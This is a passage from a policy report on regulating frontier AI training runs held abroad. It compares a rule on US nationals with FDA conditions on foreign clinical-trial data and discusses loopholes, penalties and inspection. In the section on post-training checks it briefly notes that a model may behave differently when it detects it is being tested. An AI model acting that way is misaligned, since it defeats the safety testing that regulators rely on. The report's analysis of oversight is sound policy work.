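| Stop orders | No U.S. person may continue work on the run after an order | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |

The rent for the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run described earlier would be $690 million, so a tenth of the cost would be $69 million, which would leave out most small shareholders and lenders. The government would learn from the notice that an American company was about to begin a large run on a foreign operator's machines, which it would not learn from the chip licenses or the proposed cloud rule.

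The penalty would have to be large to deter violations. At Part 810's 2023 rate, a violation lasting the whole 145-day run would cost about $16 million in civil fines, less than four days' rent. If the maximum fine were twice the transaction's value, it would be almost $1.4 billion. The threat of prison would probably matter more than fines to the executives who approve the run.

### Ways around the rule

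Creating a foreign subsidiary would not help the developer much. If the San Francisco parent chose the model, paid the rent and could order the subsidiary to stop, it would be directing and funding the run. Under the provision on controlled entities, the government also would not have to prove that the parent gave each instruction.

The developer could instead staff the run entirely with foreigners. A French engineer who is not a U.S. permanent resident is a U.S. person under export law while she is in San Francisco, but usually not after she moves to Abu Dhabi. The company's own duty would not change, but the government would find it harder to prove a violation because the people with direct knowledge would be abroad and might have no legal duty to the United States.

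Joint ventures are a harder case. Suppose an Emirati company owned 60 percent of a venture, and the San Francisco developer contributed 20 engineers and a tenth of the money. Either contribution would bring the developer under the rule. The rule would not cover a developer that only licensed its training software to the venture. Congress could extend the rule to technology transfers, as Part 810 does, but it would need to exempt published research and open-source software to keep ordinary scientific work legal. The 744.6 chip controls contain a similar exemption.

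Moving the headquarters to Abu Dhabi would free a genuinely new Emirati parent from the rule, but not the Americans who worked for it. An American founder could not direct the run, and American engineers could not work on it, until the developer met its duties. They could renounce their citizenship, as Yin did, but that takes time and can lead to a large tax bill. Yin's company disclosed in January 2026 that he would sell some of his shares to pay taxes related to the change. The rule would make it hard to move a whole company quickly, although its effect would weaken as the company replaced its American staff.

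### Objections

A broad rule could scare ordinary workers out of lawful jobs. In 2022, American toolmakers withdrew from virtually every Chinese chip plant they supported while still working out what a US rule required, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022). Gordon reported that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reports that the damage was later smaller than feared. In October 2023, BIS refined the restrictions to avoid "unintended impacts," in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

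The current text does not cover clerical staff or people who merely carry out a decision to approve a shipment. A training rule could protect workers in a similar way by punishing individuals only if they authorized the run or kept working on it after learning of a stop order. Everyone else could rely on the developer's registration. The burden on workers would also be lighter than in 2022, because the employer could make their work lawful by complying, whereas Americans in Chinese chip plants needed licenses that BIS normally refused.

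It would also be a mistake for a training rule to copy the chip controls' exemption for individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. The exemption makes sense when the aim is to keep American skills out of China, but in a training rule it would cover the San Francisco developer's own staff.

A rule on nationals can also conflict with the host country's law. Since 1996 the European Union has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and Canada has a similar law on Cuba. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian stores stopped selling Cuban-made pajamas because of the American embargo, and put them back on sale after Canada began an investigation. The amended civil rights law excuses an employer from complying when compliance would violate the law of the country where the employee works.

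That exception would suit notices and reports, but it would be dangerous for stop orders, because a host country that wanted the model could pass a law requiring the run to continue. Congress could leave stop orders out of the exception. Stop orders would probably rarely conflict with the host's law, because few governments would have a reason to punish a foreign customer for switching off chips it had paid for.

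The rule would not reveal a run that everyone involved kept secret. The small number of Part 810 prosecutions may mean that few people break that rule, or that investigators seldom catch those who do. An offshore run would leave more evidence because the rent would pass through banks. The developer's employees would also have a personal reason to ask whether the company had filed its notice.

Detection matters less for a company that wants to stay within the law. If a developer goes abroad because the law does not apply there, extending the law would remove its reason to go. The American toolmakers left Chinese plants in 2022 before BIS had to catch them violating the rules. For a developer already prepared to commit a crime, the rule would add penalties but would not provide inspectors to detect violations.

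The effect on talent is the hardest to judge. ICAS cites a study which found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. This shows that scientists will leave, but it is weak evidence against a rule on training. The increase came before the 2022 chip rule, and at a time when the Justice Department's China Initiative, which investigated alleged transfers of technology to China, had made many of these scientists feel unwelcome. A training rule would not single out any ethnic group. It would also apply equally in the United States and abroad, so a researcher would gain nothing by moving a run to Johor while still living in California. Researchers might still leave for good, or never come, if the underlying duties became severe, such as a waiting period that kept them from using their best models for many months.

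### The California company and the Chinese company

A nationality rule fits the California company's case because nearly everything the run needs, apart from the chips, is American. The rule would apply whether the data center's operator was American, Emirati or Malaysian, though the US government would still need the host country's help to inspect the site or switch off the machines.

The same rule would barely affect Alibaba. Its headquarters and most of its engineers are in China, and it can pay a Malaysian operator without using American investors. The rule could stop U.S. citizens from working on the run, but AMEC's experience suggests that a determined company would replace them or that some would change their citizenship. For Chinese developers, controls on the chips themselves, such as the November 2026 remote-access rule, work better.

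## Foreign clinical trials: how drug regulators set conditions on evidence produced abroad

A government can also set conditions on the finished product without regulating the foreign site. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this for decades with clinical trials. Companies run many trials in countries where the FDA cannot enforce American law, but the FDA can refuse to approve a drug for sale if it does not trust the results. A similar rule for AI would cover a model trained in Abu Dhabi if the developer wanted American customers, but it would have much less effect on a model the developer never sold.

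### Why trials moved abroad

Before testing an unapproved drug on people in the United States, a company must file an investigational new drug application. The FDA then has 30 days to review the plan and can stop the trial from starting. *Challenges to FDA’s Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the health department's inspector general, explains why this duty does not cover trials held entirely abroad. Federal law bans unapproved drugs from interstate commerce, and the application exempts a company from that ban. The ban does not apply to a trial held entirely abroad, so the company needs no exemption. Drug law therefore lets a company avoid a duty that arises before a trial by holding the trial abroad, a gap that California's SB 53 does not have.

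Foreign trials can also be much faster and cheaper. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *US–China life sciences policy developments* (2026), a Phase 1 trial, which tests a drug's safety and dosage in a small group, takes seven months on average in China and 17 or more in the United States, and costs 32 to 52 percent less in China. Bollyky (2026), in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, testimony to Congress, adds that China has many previously untreated patients, and hospitals that can enroll hundreds of them at one site. China has also cut its approval process from years to weeks.

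Lighter oversight is part of the attraction, but how large a part is unclear. The FDA's 30-day review accounts for only about a tenth of the ten-month difference. Preparing the application can take much longer. DLA Piper reports that new FDA guidance could save companies six to 12 months by discouraging them from submitting unnecessary manufacturing data.

China's share of new trials worldwide rose from 1 percent in 2009 to about 30 percent in 2024, according to Bollyky. *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, an article in the advocacy group Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, cites a study which found that the American share of early-stage drug programs fell from 48.2 percent in 2015 to 37.4 percent in 2024, while China's rose from 8 percent to 32.3 percent. But the world total nearly doubled, so the number of American programs still grew from about 5,000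 to 7,100. DLA Piper reports that Chinese organizations started 89 percent of China's Phase 1 trials in 2025, and American and European ones only 5 percent. Most of the shift therefore comes from Chinese companies testing their own drugs at home, so it is weaker evidence that American companies are moving trials abroad to avoid the FDA than it first appears.

### What the FDA and the European Union require

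The FDA accepts a foreign trial that it did not authorize in advance if the trial meets the conditions of the regulation 21 CFR 312.120. The main condition, quoted in LegalFix's *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND*, is that the trial follow "good clinical practice," a standard for designing, running, recording and reporting trials so that the data are credible and participants are safe. An independent ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts and keep reviewing it, and participants must give informed consent. The FDA must also be able to inspect the site to check the data if it considers this necessary.

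The company has to submit the investigators' qualifications, a detailed summary of the trial plan and a record of the ethics committee's review. It must keep its records for two years after the FDA decides on the drug. If a trial does not meet the conditions, the FDA will not count it in the drug's favor but will still examine the data, so a company cannot use a badly run trial to hide a safety problem.

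A second regulation, 21 CFR 314.106, adds three tests when an application rests on foreign data alone. FindLaw reprints them:

- The data must apply to the American population and American medical practice.
- The investigators must have recognized competence.
- The data must be valid without an inspection, or the FDA must be able to validate them through an inspection "or other appropriate means."

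The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign data* (2006) has the same wording. A company planning a multi-year trial can rely on these tests far more than a chip buyer could on the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule.

The annex to the European Union's main directive on medicines requires foreign trials to have followed principles equivalent to the EU's own on ethics and good clinical practice. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, sets a similar condition for foreign trials that a company cites when seeking permission for a new trial in Europe. If the cited trial is recent, the company must also have entered it in a public register before it began. The European Commission can examine a foreign country's whole system for regulating trials, as well as individual sites.

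European regulators have enforced these conditions after approving drugs. In January 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of generic medicines because inspectors had found manipulated heart readings at a testing company in Hyderabad, India. The agency had no evidence that the medicines had harmed anyone, but it could no longer rely on the studies used to approve them.

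### From the Declaration of Helsinki to good clinical practice

The FDA used to require foreign trials to follow either the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles, or the host country's law, whichever gave participants more protection (Federal Register, 2008). A new rule replaced this test with a requirement to follow good clinical practice and took effect on October 27, 2008, according to FDA guidance. The FDA already accepted foreign trials of this kind before the new rule, although Bollyky's testimony implies that the rule first allowed companies to submit them.

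Health advocates thought the change weakened ethical protections, according to Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized*. Later versions of the declaration restrict the use of placebos when a proven treatment exists, and address participants' access to the drug after the trial. Good clinical practice covers both in much less detail. The change gave the FDA a standard that inspectors could check against a clinic's records and that an outside association could not rewrite.

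An AI regulator would also be tempted to check whether a developer's file on a training run in Abu Dhabi was complete, rather than whether the developer should have started the run, because completeness is easier to check.

### Inspections and refusals

The inspector general's 2010 study examined the drugs that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of 121 applications with usable information, 80 percent included foreign data, and ten relied on it entirely. The FDA had inspected 45 of 6,485 foreign sites, or 0.7 percent, compared with 1.9 percent of American sites. It inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, which had 13,628 trial participants. Inspectors generally had a week for each foreign site, including travel, and had trouble getting visas and translators.

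These rates understate how strong the FDA's checks were, because the agency inspected at least one site for almost every new drug and favored sites with many participants. A company with a new drug could not count on avoiding inspection, even though any single clinic was unlikely to be visited.

Inspection coverage in China has been especially thin. Bollyky cites a study of 2,732 inspections between January 2016 and July 2023, of which 20 were in China and 93 percent were in the United States. The FDA also often learns about an early trial abroad only when the company submits the results. By then, Bollyky points out, it is too late to undo any harm to participants. The inspector general had warned of the same problem 16 years earlier.

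The FDA has nonetheless refused drugs whose foreign evidence fell short. In February 2022 its advisers voted 14 to 1 that sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly, needed more trials before a decision. The main trial had run only in China. BioPharm International's *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data* reports that the FDA objected because the participants did not reflect the racial diversity of the American population. The trial had also compared the drug plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although American patients already had a better option. The companies replied that they had followed international guidelines meant to spare them repeating trials in every country. The FDA declined to approve the drug the following month.

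A trial held only in China can still help a drug win approval. In April 2025 the FDA approved penpulimab, a cancer drug, with support from such a trial after inspecting three of its investigators in China, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026). In November 2026 the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Akeso and its American partner Summit, because it had not been shown to extend patients' lives, according to Gardner's *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (2026). The rejection is therefore not evidence of a bias against foreign trials.

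### The tightening of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA halted new trials that sent certain genetic samples from Americans to China, citing espionage concerns, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. RTTNews' *FDA Halts New Clinical Trials That Export Americans’ Cells to Hostile Countries* explains that an exemption in a data security rule had allowed companies to send the samples abroad for processing. The halt was closer to an export control than to a test of foreign evidence.

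In September 2026, four senior FDA officials wrote in *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026) that the agency must be able to validate data whether a trial took place "in Boston or Beijing." They promised to conduct more foreign inspections, including of Phase 1 trials, and to give more publicity to cases where a site denies access. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026) notes that the FDA can refuse data from a site it cannot inspect and can withdraw an approval that depended on false data. Audits have found invented participants, false laboratory results and concealed side effects.

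The statement followed reports of three deaths in gene therapy trials in China. Two members of Congress had asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had recently audited the trial site, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. A House committee went further in a draft report that would have the FDA ignore data from sites in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea when a company applied to start an American trial. The report would not have the force of law, according to DLA Piper. BioCentury's *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026) argues that a related congressional inquiry rests on little evidence and that the ethical problems it cites are not unique to China.

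Banning trials by country is easier to enforce than judging each site, but it excludes good trials along with bad ones. Judging each site is fairer, provided that inspectors can get in. On November 23, 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP publicized a case in which inspectors could not get in, in *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital*.

The U.S. government is also trying to make domestic drug trials more attractive. Goodwin describes a proposal to halve the application fee for drugs with at least one Phase 1 trial based in the United States. An AI regulator could similarly offer a faster review to developers that train their models domestically or in countries that admit inspectors.

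### A rule for models

A company that wants FDA approval has to persuade a clinic in Beijing to keep records and admit inspectors, and the company bears the loss if the clinic refuses. The FDA therefore does not have to give the clinic any orders. According to the September statement, "sponsors and clinical investigators must open their doors to the FDA."

A similar rule for AI could bar companies from offering American customers a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless they can show how they trained, tested and secured it, wherever they did so. The EU's AI Act already imposes its duties on companies that place models on the EU market. The Secure AI Act would do the same in the United States, but it would not give regulators the power to refuse approval, which is what gives the FDA its influence over foreign trials.

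| Condition for a drug | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Good clinical practice | A public standard for training, testing and security |
| Ethics committee approval before the trial | An independent review of the risks before the run |
| A register entry before the trial, as in the EU | A notice to the regulator before the run |
| Trial records | Training logs, test results, security logs and the operator's usage records |
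| Access to the site | A clause in the lease that admits inspectors |
| Results of all trials, including unfavorable ones | Records of every model that helped produce the one on sale |

Under this rule, a San Francisco developer would ask the Abu Dhabi operator for an inspection clause before signing a lease, much as Goodwin advises drug companies to consider the FDA's access when they choose trial sites. An operator that refused would lose the customer. The United States would not need a treaty with the Emirates or a condition on a chip license. The Emirati government could still keep an inspector out, but then the developer could not sell the model.

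The rule could also affect the run long before the sale, because a developer that hoped to sell the model would have to register the run before starting it. The U.S. government would then learn about the Abu Dhabi run beforehand, which none of the published terms for Gulf data centers would ensure.

The record of related models closes a loophole. A developer could train a very large model in Johor, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller model for sale. If the rule covered only the smaller model, the regulator might never learn of the larger one. The FDA deals with a similar problem by requiring companies to submit all their trial results, not just those that best support the drug.

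"Offer" would need a broad definition. Anthropic first made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected partners, and other companies let anyone download their models for free. A developer could also serve American users from computers in Malaysia. The rule should cover all of these.

Frontier training runs would be easier to inspect than drug trials because there are far fewer of them. The inspector general put the cost of an FDA inspection at about $40,000, so visiting all 6,485 foreign sites in its study would have cost about $260 million. Even a $1 million inspection would add less than 0.2 percent to the $690 million rent for the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run described earlier.

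The threat of refusal would be strong for a company with many American customers. If a new model brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue of roughly $25 billion a year, and half of the model's sales were in the United States, losing the American market would cost Anthropic $2.5 billion a year, more than three times the rent. Alibaba, which does most of its business in China, would have much less to lose.

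Refusal can also deprive buyers of useful products. Bollyky acknowledges that some medicines from China may greatly benefit American patients, and a model with poor records might be safe and useful too. A drug company can run another trial, but a developer cannot recreate a log it never kept and might have to repeat the whole training run. The regulator could accept extra tests in place of a few missing records, as the FDA may accept "other appropriate means" of validation. If the regulator did this routinely, developers would have little reason to keep the logs.

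### What a regulator could check after training

Testing is the part of drug regulation that carries over best to AI. An AI regulator could run its own safety tests on the finished weights in days or weeks, whereas the FDA cannot repeat a clinical trial without recruiting new patients. The FDA's concern about whether foreign participants resemble American patients mostly doesn't apply, because the same weights behave the same way in Abu Dhabi and Ohio. Tests can still miss dangerous abilities, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

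Training records are harder to trust. An inspector could compare the developer's logs with the operator's bills and interview the engineers, but technical methods for proving how a developer trained a model are still at the research stage. Security is the hardest to verify afterwards. An inspector can examine locks, guards and access logs, but a skilled thief may have copied the weights without leaving a trace.

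### Harm before any sale

A drug trial puts both the participants and the patients who later take the drug at risk. Control over sales protects the patients well, because the FDA decides before the drug reaches them, but it protects participants abroad poorly, because the company has already given them the drug when it applies for approval. The prospect of an inspection helps somewhat by giving the company a reason to treat participants properly, but the deaths in China happened despite the rules on foreign data.

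People outside an AI company are in a similar position to the trial participants, except that nobody has asked for their consent. If a thief copies the weights from the Johor cluster in the tenth week of training, a regulator that blocks the model's sale a year later cannot undo the theft. Blocking the sale also cannot undo harm from the other dangers that METR gave as reasons to regulate before release.

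| Aim of a training-stage rule | Would a condition on sale achieve it? |
|---|---|
| Safety tests before public use | Yes; the regulator could repeat them |
| A risk review before training | Mostly, for developers that plan to sell the model |
| Notice that a run has begun | Yes, if registration in advance is a condition and the developer plans to sell |
| Protection of the weights | Partly; it encourages good security but cannot reverse a theft |
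| A halt to a dangerous run | No; it only threatens the developer with a later loss |
| Limits on internal use, such as a waiting period | No, if the developer keeps the model private |

A drug company also has little use for a drug it cannot sell, but an AI developer can use an unsold model to write software, trade in financial markets or design the next model. The recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to slow down could happen entirely inside a company, through several generations of models that no customer used.

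A condition on the company could narrow this gap. The FDA can disqualify investigators who deliberately and repeatedly break its rules. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from selling any model if it had carried out a large training run without registering it. A San Francisco company that kept its newest model private but earned billions from older ones would risk losing all of its American sales. The regulator would still have to discover the private run, which an application to sell an older model would not reveal.

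Even this stronger rule would not affect an organization that sells no models in the United States, such as a government laboratory, a trading firm that keeps its model for its own use, or a new company whose investors are willing to wait for a more powerful model. To regulate such organizations, the United States would have to rely on its power over its own nationals, its power over the chips, or help from the host country.
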